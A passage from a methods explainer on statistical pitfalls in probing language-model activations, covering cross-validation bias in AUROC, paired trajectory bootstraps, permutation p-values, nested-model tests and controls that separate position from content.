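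The bias can also be upward. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, describe a model that outputs 1/(number of training positives) − 1/(number of training negatives). In the example above, it gives every held-out positive 1/4 − 1/5 = +0.05 and every held-out negative −0.05, so the AUROC is 1.

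The bias may not cancel when we subtract one probe's score from another's, because it depends on the penalty. A ridge penalty pulls predictions towards the training share of positives, which makes the second term more important. *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias of some prediction model performance measures* (Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues, 2023) compared ridge with unpenalized logistic regression. In its worst simulated case, pooling lowered ridge's AUROC by 0.274 and the unpenalized model's by about a quarter as much. On health data from 198 people, the pooled AUROC was 0.468 for ridge and 0.54 without a penalty, while the other validation methods gave the models similar scores. A positional baseline and a joint probe with different amounts of shrinkage could score differently for the same reason.

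Geroldinger and colleagues also found that tuning ridge on the pooled leave-one-out AUROC tends to give penalties that are too weak. Measures computed one example at a time, such as the squared error of the predicted probability, were nearly unbiased. Log loss is also computed per example, so it is the safer choice for the inner folds in step 3.

For the final score, a researcher can put about a fifth of the trajectories in each fold, calculate AUROC within each fold and average the results. This estimate is noisier when folds are small, as Montoya Perez and colleagues point out. *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques* (Airola and colleagues, 2011) instead recommends leave-pair-out cross-validation, which holds out one positive and one negative, trains on the rest, and records whether the trained model ranks the positive above the negative. In simulations, this method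 was almost unbiased and varied as little as the best alternatives. For agent data, the natural version holds out two trajectories at a time. With 105 trajectories, this takes 5,460 fits for each probe, which is feasible for a linear probe on a reduced set of inputs.

### The layer-0 result

Sun and Kazakov's probe on layer 0, the raw token embedding, had a pooled AUROC of 0.205. They interpreted this as a decision boundary with its sign reversed, flipped the score to 0.795, and concluded that the embedding layer already carries information about dependencies. The flipped score matches their positional baseline.

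Reversing a probe is legitimate if the researcher knows in advance that it ranks examples backwards. Here, each of the 105 probes was trained to score positives above negatives, and the researcher could tell that the pooled ranking was backwards only by looking at the held-out labels. Someone who trained a probe on all 105 runs and applied it to a new run would have no reason to reverse it.

It is also unclear what information the probe could have used. Qwen adds no position to its embeddings, so a layer-0 vector depends only on the token. Sun and Kazakov take the vector at the end of each tool call, where a fixed format probably allows only a few different tokens. A random-weights model also gives those tokens distinct vectors, so a linear probe on its layer 0, which scored 0.533, should find much the same information.

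Pooling does the most damage when the inputs carry so little information, but the five-and-five example can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and Kazakov used balanced class weights, which give the positives the same total weight as the negatives. With these weights, a model that ignores its inputs predicts 0.5 every time, so every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5.

Balanced weights don't remove the bias when the inputs sort examples into groups. Suppose there are two possible tokens, A and B, and each occurs with five positives and five negatives, so the token doesn't help predict the label. Leaving out a positive with token A leaves four positives and five negatives with that token in the training data, and after balancing, the predicted probability for A is 0.47. If the example left out is a negative, the probability is 0.53. The same happens with B, so every held-out negative scores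 higher than every held-out positive and the AUROC is 0 again. Parker and colleagues expected a bias of this kind from subgroups within the classes but left its analysis to later work.

It is unclear whether this happened at layer 0. For example, the relation between tokens and dependencies might actually differ between runs. Calculating AUROC within larger folds would help settle this, as would choosing the sign on half of the trajectories and testing it on the other half.

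Parker and colleagues also suggest shuffling the labels many times and checking whether the average AUROC is 0.5. Sun and Kazakov did this 500 times for their main seven-layer probe and got an average of 0.491, so pooling seems to have introduced little bias there. But they shuffled labels across all pairs, which evens out the share of positives across runs, and uneven shares are a source of the bias. Exchanging whole sets of labels between runs of equal length would be a stricter check.

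The flip affects one of their conclusions about depth. They report that the signal for direct dependencies rises by 0.07, from 0.795 at layer 0 to 0.864 at layer 14, and that the multi-hop signal rises about twice as fast. If layer 0 has no usable information, its AUROC should be 0.5, which makes the rise for direct dependencies 0.36.

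## How should the AUROC gain and its uncertainty be reported?

The predictions stored during cross-validation, one row per example, are enough to calculate both AUROCs and the gain. But another 105 runs of the same agent would give a different gain, and a reader can't judge a figure like +0.0775 without knowing how much it would vary. The bootstrap estimates this variation by drawing new datasets from the one already collected.

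### The paired cluster bootstrap

1. Calculate both AUROCs on all the rows and subtract. This is the estimate.
2. Draw as many trajectories as the dataset contains, with replacement. Some will come up more than once, and about 37% won't come up at all.
3. Keep every row of every trajectory drawn. A trajectory that comes up twice contributes its rows twice.
4. Calculate both AUROCs on this resample and store the difference.
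5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times.
6. Take an interval from the stored differences.

Resampling individual rows instead of whole trajectories would usually make the interval too narrow. Suppose someone copied every row ten times. The copies would add no information and wouldn't change the AUROC, but a bootstrap over rows would treat the dataset as ten times larger and shrink the standard error by a factor of √10, about 3.2. A bootstrap that keeps each trajectory's rows together would give the same interval as before. Pairs of calls from one run aren't exact copies, but they have a lot in common.

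The number of positive-negative comparisons does not indicate precision either. Li and colleagues test whether a probe can detect malicious instructions planted in what a web agent reads. For each type of attack, they have 20 positive steps and about 200 negative ones, which make about 4,000 comparisons, but all of these come from 20 trajectories, so they resample the trajectories. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) resamples patients for the same reason, since one of its test sets has 2,489 scans from 973 people.

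If several trajectories attempt the same task, the researcher should resample whole tasks rather than individual trajectories, as Sun and Kazakov do on their additional benchmarks. If the final score is the average of AUROCs computed within each fold, each resample should draw trajectories separately within each fold and average the resulting AUROCs in the same way.

AUROC needs at least one positive and one negative, so when positives are rare, it may be impossible to compute on some resamples. Sun and Kazakov had nine multi-hop pairs from the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, and their interval for the gain was wide, from +0.099 to +0.388. If those pairs came from only three of the 60 tasks, about 5% of resamples would contain no positives. The number of trajectories with at least one positive is therefore worth reporting alongside the total.

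*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Observation-Calibrated Self-Distillation* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares two scores that rate an agent's actions in simulated household tasks. The scores separate valid actions from invalid ones with AUROCs of 0.654 and 0.707. The paper applies a trajectory-level bootstrap to the difference between these AUROCs and plots the improvement with its own interval, in addition to an interval for each AUROC.

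### Percentile and BCa intervals

The simplest choice is the percentile interval, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the stored differences. With 2,000 resamples, its ends are roughly the 50th and 1,950th values in sorted order.

This works well when the stored differences spread evenly around the estimate. An AUROC close to 1 has more room to fall than to rise, so its bootstrap distribution often leans to one side. The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) allows for this by reading off different percentiles. For a 95% interval, the lower percentile is

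Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) )

and the upper one has +1.96 in place of −1.96. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The bias correction z₀ is the value for which Φ(z₀) equals the share of stored differences below the original estimate. The acceleration a reflects how the estimate's spread changes with its size. To find it, the researcher leaves out one trajectory at a time, recalculates the gain, and measures how skewed the resulting values are.

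If half of the stored differences lie below the estimate and a is 0, the formula returns the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which are the endpoints of the percentile interval. If 55% lie below the estimate and a is still 0, z₀ is 0.126 and the interval runs from the 4.4th percentile to the 98.6th.

Sun and Kazakov describe the intervals on their AUROCs as BCa but don't say which type of interval they used for the gain. That interval extends 0.046 below the estimate and 0.050 above it. Because it is nearly symmetric, the choice of type probably made little difference.

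### What pairing buys

The joint probe's AUROC of 0.869 has an interval from 0.801 to 0.930. A 95% interval from a normal distribution is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 0.033. The paper gives no interval for the positional baseline. If the baseline had the same standard error and its errors were independent of the joint probe's, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 0.033 = 0.047. The 95% interval for the gain of 0.0775 would then run from −0.014 to +0.169, which includes zero.

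The paired interval runs from +0.032 to +0.127, which implies a standard error of 0.024. It is narrower than an unpaired interval because some runs are hard for both probes. A resample with many hard runs lowers both AUROCs, and most of the drop cancels in the subtraction. If both probes have standard error s and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2s²(1 − ρ), which gives ρ of about 0.73 here. Matching this precision without pairing would have required about 3.7 times as many trajectories, roughly 390.

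Another comparison in the same paper doesn't require a guess about a missing interval. Sun and Kazakov compare the activation probe with a decoder that uses word overlap, tool names and position:

| | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.869 | 0.801 to 0.930 |
| Decoder without activations | 0.830 | 0.748 to 0.898 |
| Paired difference | +0.039 | +0.012 to +0.063 |

The two separate intervals mostly overlap, but the paired interval excludes zero. The implied correlation is 0.94. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two probes perform equally well on the same data.

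Claims that compare two gains need a paired interval too. For the gap of 0.131 between the trained model and the random-weights model, Sun and Kazakov point out that the intervals of the two gains don't overlap. They could have calculated the gap on every resample to get an interval for the gap itself.

### What fixed predictions leave out

The bootstrap described above reuses the stored predictions without refitting the probes, so its interval covers the variation from testing these probes on different trajectories but not from training them on different trajectories. The variation from training can be large when a probe has 10,240 inputs and about 1,100 training examples.

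Researchers differ in how openly they state the limits of their intervals. Li and colleagues state that all their intervals hold for one trained probe and one split of the data, and that they omit uncertainty from the choice of training trajectories, probe training, the set of attack templates, and the decision to add some diagnostics after seeing the first results. Wang (2026), in *An Exploratory Pilot Analysis of Paired PD-L1 and Siglec-15 SPR Sensorgrams*, calls the method a "fixed-score bootstrap", which makes the limitation part of the name. That study has only 20 patients, and its AUROC of 0.570 has an interval from 0.300 to 0.820. Sun and Kazakov mention refitting the probe for their label permutations but not for the bootstrap, so their intervals probably rest on fixed predictions.

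Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, reports both kinds of interval. Lu tests whether a probe for correct answers tracks actual correctness or the model's own judgement of its answer. The directions are fitted in the activations on one subject, such as mathematics, and tested on another, such as films. For the intervals around the layer-by-layer curves, Lu keeps each fitted direction fixed and resamples only the test questions. For the main result, Lu resamples the training and test questions independently and refits the directions every time.

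Refitting is harder when the same trajectories are used for training and testing. All copies of a trajectory must go into the same fold, and a resample of 105 trajectories contains only about 67 different ones on average. The refitted joint probe has less varied data to train on, so its gains may fall systematically below the original estimate. The spread of the refitted gains is useful as a standard error, but their percentiles may be misleading. A check that takes less compute is to repeat the cross-validation with several random divisions into folds, though this captures only the variation due to the division.

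### Zero resamples out of 2,000 is not a p-value

None of the 2,000 bootstrap resamples gave a gain of zero or less, which Sun and Kazakov report as p < 5 × 10⁻⁴. A p-value is the probability of a gain at least as large as the observed one if the activations added nothing. The bootstrap resamples the observed data without imposing that condition, so its gains centre near +0.0775 instead of zero. The share at or below zero shows how far the estimate lies from zero relative to its spread, which only approximates a p-value.

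The count is also too coarse to support the printed bound. With a standard error of 0.024, the estimate is 3.2 standard errors above zero. If the resampled gains were normally distributed, a share of about 0.0007 would fall below zero, or 1.4 in 2,000 resamples on average. A count of zero would then occur about a quarter of the time, even though the true share is above 5 × 10⁻⁴.

Permutation tests simulate the case where there is no effect. In Sun and Kazakov's 500 label shuffles, the best refitted probe scored 0.565, far below the 0.869 scored with the real labels. They define the p-value as the share of shuffles that match or beat the real score. That share is 0, and they report p < 10⁻⁴.

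The 500 shuffles can't support that figure. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that if b of m random permutations match or beat the real result, the p-value to report is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

A permutation test with m shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/(m + 1). If there is no effect, the real score comes from the same distribution as the m shuffled scores, so it has a 1/(m + 1) chance of being the highest. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. A p-value below 10⁻⁴ takes at least 10,000 shuffles. The paper reports p < 0.005 for its tests with 200 shuffles, which is possible because 1/201 is about 0.00498.

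The formula is still valid, but slightly conservative, when the same permutation can be drawn twice. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) has the conditions and proofs, and notes that counting the original arrangement as one of the permutations gives the same result.

For a single test, the difference between a p-value of 0 and one of 0.002 rarely changes a conclusion, but it can when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has an effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. A study that probes many properties at many layers could have the same problem.

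Shuffling the labels also tests the wrong hypothesis for a conditional contribution, because it breaks their connection to position as well as to the activations. The positional baseline's 0.792 is higher than the best of the 500 shuffles. So the test shows that the probe can predict the labels, but not that the activations add anything to position.

A better permutation for this purpose swaps all of a run's activations with those of another run of the same length, while leaving the labels in place. Each vector still comes from the same call number in a run of the same length, so all five positional features match, but it no longer comes from the run whose labels the probe must predict. Refitting the joint probe after each swap shows the gains that occur when the activations carry information about position but not about the particular run. The formula above then gives a p-value for the real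 gain. The method needs several runs of each length, so it may be impractical for long agent runs whose lengths rarely match.

### Testing an added predictor

Biostatisticians face the same problem when they ask whether a new blood marker improves an existing risk score. DeLong's test is the usual way to compare AUROCs. As *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains, the test divides the difference between the two AUROCs by an estimate of its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. The standard error accounts for the fact that both AUROCs come from the same examples.

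DeLong's test can fail for nested models, where the smaller model is a special case of the larger one. The positional baseline is nested in the joint probe in this way. Demler and colleagues (2012), as summarized in *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma*, found that the difference in AUROC doesn't follow a normal distribution if the new predictor adds nothing. The test then produces far fewer false positives than its nominal rate, and it misses many real improvements. Vickers and colleagues (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, likewise find serious validity problems with comparing the AUROCs of nested models.

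An estimator in *Zipper* (2023) is simple enough to show why the normal distribution fails. Let the baseline predict 0 for every value, and let the larger model predict the average of the training data, Ȳ_train. On test data with average Ȳ_test, the larger model reduces the mean squared error by

2 × Ȳ_test × Ȳ_train − Ȳ_train²

If the true mean is μ, the gain with perfect knowledge of it is μ². With 100 training values and 100 test values, all with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated gain is roughly normal with a standard error of about 0.2 when μ is 1. When μ is 0, the training and test averages are both close to zero and the formula multiplies them together, so the standard error falls to about 0.024 and the distribution is skewed. The average estimated gain is then −0.01, because estimating a mean that is really zero adds error to the larger model's predictions. The usual formula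 for the standard error is proportional to μ, so it gives zero here and the gain can't be divided by it.

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version that covers AUROC, accuracy and a rescaled form of log loss. It defines a feature's importance as the best possible score with all features minus the best possible score without that feature. When the importance is zero, the two best predictors perform equally well, and the influence of each example cancels in the subtraction, to a first approximation. A test that scores both models on the same data may then give too many false positives or almost none, depending on how the researcher fits the models. A bootstrap interval may also be unreliable here, because its validity usually depends on the same first-order approximation.

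The problem is less severe if the question is only whether two fitted models differ in AUROC in the population. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (2013) notes that DeLong's method was designed for this comparison, in which both models are already trained and are scored on independent test data. The models may be nested. Held-out predictions come close to meeting this condition, although cross-validation uses several pairs of probes with overlapping training data. An interval entirely above zero is therefore still reasonable evidence that the fitted joint probe ranks new examples better than the fitted baseline does. An interval that includes zero is much weaker evidence about whether a better-fitted joint probe could have improved on the baseline.

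To keep the test valid when the true gain is zero, Williamson and colleagues propose splitting the sample and estimating one model's score on one part and the other model's on the rest. For agent data, the split should keep each trajectory whole. The drawback is that the comparison is no longer paired. If either probe has a standard error of 0.033 on all 105 retail runs, scoring each probe on half of them would give a gain of about 0.0775 ± 0.129. The interval would exclude zero only with about 290 runs, so sample splitting would probably miss the effect in a study of this size.

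Demler and colleagues recommend first testing whether the new predictor is associated with the outcome, and estimating the change in AUROC only if it is. Vickers and colleagues also argue for a single test. They show that a regression test of the predictor and a test of the AUROC gain address the same hypothesis, so requiring both to be significant only makes real improvements harder to detect.

Their preferred regression tests, the likelihood-ratio and Wald tests, don't carry over directly to a probe with more weights than examples, a penalty and dependent rows. The researcher could instead reduce the activations to a single held-out score, as in stacking, and test that score's coefficient in a regression that also includes position. The standard error has to treat the trajectory as the unit. The researcher could also exchange activations between runs of the same length, which doesn't rely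 on a normal distribution. Whichever test the researcher uses, they should still report the AUROC gain and its interval to show how large the gain is. *Limited Incremental Value* cautions that Demler and colleagues did not check how reliable such intervals are when the true gain is zero.

### Setting a margin in advance

With enough trajectories, even a trivial gain will be statistically significant. Williamson and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether the contribution exceeds a chosen threshold β instead of zero. The lower end of the retail interval, +0.032, is above a threshold of 0.03 but below the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues chose for their study. A fixed threshold for the AUROC gain is also harder to reach when the baseline is strong, so the choice of threshold should take the expected baseline into account.

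A claim that the activations add nothing also needs a margin, with the upper end of the interval below it. Li and colleagues explain that an interval that includes chance isn't enough, because with 20 trajectories an AUROC interval such as 0.327 to 0.647 includes 0.5 but is also consistent with moderate effects. The TaskBench interval for the advantage of activations alone over position alone, −0.047 to +0.007, is much more informative. It makes an advantage of more than 0.01 unlikely, though it doesn't bound the gain from a joint probe.

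Thresholds set in advance are useful even when they turn out to be wrong. Sun and Kazakov had decided to flag any benchmark with a positional baseline above 0.85 AUROC as one where position provides nearly all the information. ComplexFuncBench had a baseline of 0.872, yet activations scored 0.060 higher than position. Because the paper reports both the threshold and this result, readers can see that a strong baseline didn't rule out a gain.

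### Choosing among layers

When dozens of layers are probed, the highest score is usually too high because each score is noisy. The agent study recorded 65 layers. Suppose they all had the same true gain and each estimate had a standard error of 0.024. If the errors were independent, the best layer's estimate would exceed the true gain by about 0.057 on average. In practice, the errors are strongly correlated, because the layers are probed on the same examples and the residual stream changes gradually. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of layers, the excess would be about 0.018, still close to a quarter of the reported gain.

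The cleanest solution is to choose the layer within the training data, using the same inner folds that set the penalty. Lu avoids the choice by averaging the AUROCs of all layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth. Sun and Kazakov's main probe averages seven layers, so they don't pick a peak either. However, they compared five versions of the probe's input on the same held-out runs before choosing one, which is a milder form of selection. The version they adopted scored 0.869, and another scored 0.870.

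From layer 14 onwards, the AUROCs of the single-layer probes differ by at most 0.02, less than the standard error of about 0.033 for one AUROC. Paired confidence intervals might still show differences between some layers, but without them there is no good reason to treat layer 41, which scored highest, as special.

Testing every layer separately requires many more permutations. With 65 layers, the Bonferroni correction lowers the usual 0.05 threshold to 0.05/65, or about 0.00077. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 1,299 permutations, so with 500 no layer could pass, however strong its signal. A more efficient method applies each exchange of activations to all layers at once and records only the highest gain. Comparing the real highest gain with these maxima accounts for the selection of the best layer in a single test.

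### What to put in the table

AUROC gains look small when the baseline is strong, so the log loss of both probes belongs in the report too. The same bootstrap gives an interval for the difference in log loss, in bits. Sun and Kazakov use balanced class weights, which require a correction first. A probe trained with these weights but without any information scores 1 bit, while predicting the actual share of positives, 25%, for every pair would score 0.82 bits. Adding ln(286/843), or −1.08, to the log-odds of every prediction approximately corrects this without changing the AUROC.

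Log loss also reveals overconfidence that AUROC can't detect. A positive example with a predicted probability of 0.001 has a log loss of about 10 bits. A joint probe that nearly memorizes its training data can make several such errors, and may have a better AUROC than the baseline but a worse log loss.

The following table lists what a reader needs to judge a conditional contribution, with the values for direct dependencies in the retail tasks.

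| What to report | Sun and Kazakov's result |
|---|---|
| Number of trajectories | 105 |
| Trajectories with at least one positive | Not reported |
| Number of examples | 1,129, of which 286 positive |
| Positional features | i, j, j − i, n and j/n, as raw numbers |
| AUROC of the positional baseline | 0.792, without an interval |
| AUROC of the joint probe | 0.869 (0.801 to 0.930) |
| Difference in AUROC, with paired interval | +0.0775 (+0.032 to +0.127) |
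| Log loss of both probes and the difference, in bits | Not reported |
| Bootstrap | 2,000 resamples of whole trajectories, with no mention of refitting |
| Smallest gain of interest, set in advance | Not reported |
| Choice of layers | Average of seven layers, after a comparison of five input versions |
| Gain with shuffled activations | Not reported |

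## What other ways are there to separate position from content, and what have they found?

Conditional probing changes the probe's input without changing the labels. Other methods keep the activations and change the labels, compare only examples from the same position, or subtract the effect of position statistically. These methods estimate different quantities, so their results can differ from the conditional contribution measured on the same data.

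### Random labels tied to position

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, two years before conditional probing. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can only predict these labels by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task. A probe with a high score on the real task but low selectivity may have succeeded by memorizing words.

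Plain label permutation, which Sun and Kazakov used, can give the same word one label in the training data and another in the test data, so even a powerful probe should score at chance on held-out examples. A control task's labels follow a rule that also holds in the test data, so the control score shows how well a probe can learn an arbitrary rule of that kind.

Mehrafarin and Konstas tie the random labels to position instead. Their real label is whether a pasted vector leads to the correct answer. In their origin control, every vector at the same token position gets the same random label, and the share of positives matches that of the real labels. A probe can predict the random labels on new questions only by recovering the position.

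Selectivity against this control is hard to interpret, because the real label may depend on position much more simply than the random label does. In the invented coding agent's runs, the activations encoded only whether a step was early or late, and the probe's AUROC was 0.90. An origin control would label five of the ten steps positive at random. If k of those five are late steps, the early-late distinction gives an AUROC of k/5, or 1 − k/5 when most are early. The average over all 252 choices is 0.64, so selectivity averages +0.26 even though the activations encode only position.

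The opposite error is also possible. If a probe can identify every step exactly, the control's AUROC is 1, so selectivity can't be positive, whatever else the activations contain.

### Shuffling labels within each position

Mehrafarin and Konstas use a within-position control that preserves the real relationship between position and label. Within each fold, they shuffle the real labels among the vectors at each position. If 30 of 100 runs are positive at step 5, 30 are still positive after the shuffle, but usually different ones. They then train and test a control probe on the shuffled labels.

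For the coding agent, the control probe's AUROC is 0.90, the same as the real probe's, because the early-late distinction predicts the shuffled labels as well as it predicts the real ones. Selectivity is therefore zero, which is correct for activations that contain only position.

The control probe has to recover position from the activations instead of receiving it as a number. This makes it a flexible positional baseline, because it can use any function of position that a probe of this kind can extract, and the researcher doesn't have to choose bins or splines. But its estimate of position can't be more precise than the activations allow. The exact step number gives an AUROC of 0.96 for the coding agent, so an ordinary baselined difference would be −0.06 instead of 0. The control tests whether the probe does more than detect position, but testing whether the activations improve on a step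 counter requires using the step counter as the baseline.

Within-position selectivity can also be much larger than the conditional contribution. In the earlier coin example, B revealed 90% of the flips and R revealed the rest. If B is the position, a linear probe on R can't detect which side B indicates, so the control's AUROC is 0.5 and selectivity is +0.095, compared with a conditional contribution of only +0.005.

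Selectivity can also miss information. Suppose an activation value rises as a run goes on but drops when the agent opens the right file. The two effects can cancel, leaving the real probe at chance, while the control probe still detects position. A joint probe could use the step number to subtract the trend and detect whether the agent has opened the right file.

Mehrafarin and Konstas applied both controls to 25 reasoning tasks and two models. These are the average AUROCs at the layers they used for their main results:

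| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control scores higher because position completely determines its labels. In the within-position control, some vectors at each position are labeled positive and others negative, so even a probe given the exact position would make errors.

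Within-position selectivity is positive for all 50 probes, one for each pair of task and model, so position alone does not explain most of these scores. Its importance varies by task, however. On multistep arithmetic, Llama's real probe scored 0.879 and its control scored 0.699, so position could account for a large part of the real probe's distance from chance. On object counting, Llama's real probe scored almost the same, 0.877, but its control scored only 0.531.

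The smallest selectivity was 0.042, for Qwen on a task about judging causes. The real probe scored only 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across folds, and the control scored 0.482, so almost half of the selectivity comes from the control scoring below chance. The paper gives no intervals for selectivity, and its count of 50 out of 50 includes at least one probe with no clear signal.

Two details of the procedure affect selectivity in opposite directions. The control probes use the penalties chosen for the real probes, which may be too weak for labels that are harder to predict. This would lower the control scores and inflate selectivity, but the effect is probably small next to the average selectivity of 0.28, because a typical task supplies about 12,000 balanced training vectors. The shuffle also changes little at late positions that few chains reach. Most tasks have 50 questions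 per fold, and if only one chain in a fold is still running at token 390, it keeps its own label. The control then retains some real information, which makes selectivity too low.

The control also holds only the token count fixed, not the length of the chain. At token 150, one chain may be about to finish while another is less than halfway through. If success depends on how much of the chain remains, the real probe can score higher by detecting that, and the improvement counts towards selectivity. Shuffling among vectors with similar token counts and chain lengths would remove this explanation.

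The within-position control can also be used on probes trained on one task and tested on another. These probes had an average AUROC of 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen. Control probes scored only 0.518 and 0.507, so a shared trend over positions explains little of the transfer. The origin control can't test this because each task has its own random labels.

### Comparing examples at the same position

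A researcher can also keep the labels unchanged and compare positives only with negatives from the same position. For the coding agent, this means computing an AUROC at each step and averaging the results to get a stratified AUROC. The early-late probe gives every example from the same step the same score, so every pair ties and its stratified AUROC is 0.5.

An ordinary AUROC depends little on comparisons within positions. Only 7,700 of the coding agent's 250,000 positive-negative pairs, about 3%, come from the same step. If a joint probe kept the step number's ranking of pairs from different steps and ranked every same-step pair correctly, the AUROC would rise only from 0.960 to 0.975, a conditional contribution of +0.015, while the stratified AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 1.

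Stratification is therefore much more sensitive to content when position is a strong predictor, but it uses less data. In the example, steps 1, 2, 9 and 10 drop out because all runs have the same label at each of those steps. The average also depends on how the steps are weighted. Step 8 gets 6% of the weight if each pair counts equally but 32% if each positive does, although it contains only five negatives.

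Weighting by positives gives the area under the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which Holly Janes and Margaret Pepe described in 2009:

adjusted AUROC = Σ P(position x | positive) × AUROC at position x

An ordinary ROC curve varies one threshold, shared by all positions, and plots the share of positives detected against the share of negatives flagged. The position-adjusted curve uses a separate threshold at each position to keep the false-positive rate the same at all of them. This suits a monitor that can raise its threshold as a run gets longer. When there are too many positions to treat separately, a regression can estimate how the negatives' scores change with position.

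A stratified score also depends on which probe produced the predictions. A probe trained on the activations alone learns to predict the whole label, so it may rely mostly on positional information that is useless within a stratum. The activations could still add information beyond position even if this probe's stratified AUROC is low. Stratifying the joint probe's predictions is a fairer test of what the activations can add.

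Subhnil and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a probe that predicts whether a reasoning trace will end in the right answer. They tested whether the predicted chance of success drops at the step where the trace becomes unrecoverable. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the prediction was 0.035 lower at that step than at the trace's other steps. The difference shrank to 0.005 (interval 0.004 to 0.006) when they compared that step only with steps at a similar relative position. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it shrank from 0.021 to 0.002, with an interval that included zero. Most of the apparent drop therefore came from that step's late position.

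A stricter comparison uses only cases in which the property and its rival explanation predict different results. Lu compared correct answers that the model judged wrong with wrong answers that it judged correct. A direction fitted to correctness labels should have ranked the correct answers higher, but in all eight tests on a new subject, its ranking matched the model's judgement instead. The main pattern remained when Lu matched the answers on token count.

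The coding agent has 6,150 such conflict pairs, in which the positive comes from an earlier step than the negative. A probe that encoded only the exact step would rank all of them wrongly and score 0. These pairs help show whether position or content dominates a probe's output, but they are unrepresentative by design, so the score on them is weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary runs.

### Regressing position out

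Residualization predicts a quantity from position and keeps only the part the prediction misses. Researchers can apply it to the activations before training a probe, to the labels, or to the probe's scores.

With ordinary least squares, residualized activations get exactly the same weights as they would in a joint regression with position. But a probe on the residuals alone produces a different score from the joint probe because it lacks the positional information, such as the fact that step 10 is always positive for the coding agent. Its AUROC can be lower than the positional baseline's even when the conditional contribution is positive.

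Residualization can also leave positional information behind. Suppose an activation value equals (step − 5.5)² over ten steps. The value falls and then rises symmetrically, so a linear regression on step number has zero slope and removes only the average. The residual still distinguishes the middle of a run from its ends. A regression with one-hot bins would remove the whole pattern.

Fitting the regression on the whole dataset before cross-validation causes another error, which Lukas Snoek and colleagues described in 2019 for classifiers of brain images. When the confound nearly determines the label, the average residual of all the positives is close to zero after the regression. If the positives in the training folds happen to average slightly above zero, those in the held-out fold must average below it. The probe learns that high values indicate a positive, but the reverse is true in the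 held-out fold, so it can score below chance. Snoek and colleagues recommended fitting the regression on the training folds only and applying it unchanged to the held-out fold. They also warned against dropping examples until the confound and the label are unrelated, because this tends to discard the hard cases and inflate the score.

No choice of folds helps when the confound completely determines the label. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 750 questions, 250 each from benchmarks meant to require deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After they used regression to remove the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length from the activations, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance. They concluded that the separation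 came entirely from format.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark. Regressing out the benchmark makes the average activation almost identical for all three classes, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use even if the model does represent the three kinds of reasoning. A conditional contribution would also be zero, because a baseline that included the benchmark's name would already classify every example correctly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave the more useful test, regressing out only option count and length, for later work.

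Another of their controls probably failed. The abductive questions had two options and the others had four, so a classifier given the number of options should be right about two thirds of the time. The reported accuracy is 33.3%, the same as guessing. The probe's perfect score is still not evidence of separate reasoning modes, because a probe for the source benchmark was also 100% accurate, but the results don't rule out such modes.

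### Controlling for confidence and length

The same methods apply to rival explanations other than position. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) tests whether a probe can predict a model's error on the next token better than the model's own confidence does. Carmichael residualizes the labels by marking a token as positive if the model's loss is higher than a regression on the model's confidence and the length of the activation vector would predict. The probe's result is the partial rank correlation between its score and the loss, controlling for the same two variables.

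For the small GPT-2 model, the correlation was 0.514 without controls and 0.289 with them. Across 14 models, the controls removed 60% of the raw correlation on average, and between 44% and 76% for individual models. Adding the entropy of the output distribution, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are, reduced GPT-2's correlation to 0.211, so the original controls had not captured all the relevant information in the output. A partial correlation is measured relative to the variation that the controls leave unexplained, so unlike an AUROC gain, it doesn't shrink just because the controls are strong.

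Controls can reverse a relationship as well as weaken it. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) measures how directly a model's activations move during a chain of reasoning. Directness is the distance between the first and last activation vectors divided by the length of the path between them. A path of n random steps ends about √n steps from its start, so its directness is about 1/√n. Longer chains therefore tend to look less direct even if nothing else about the reasoning changes.

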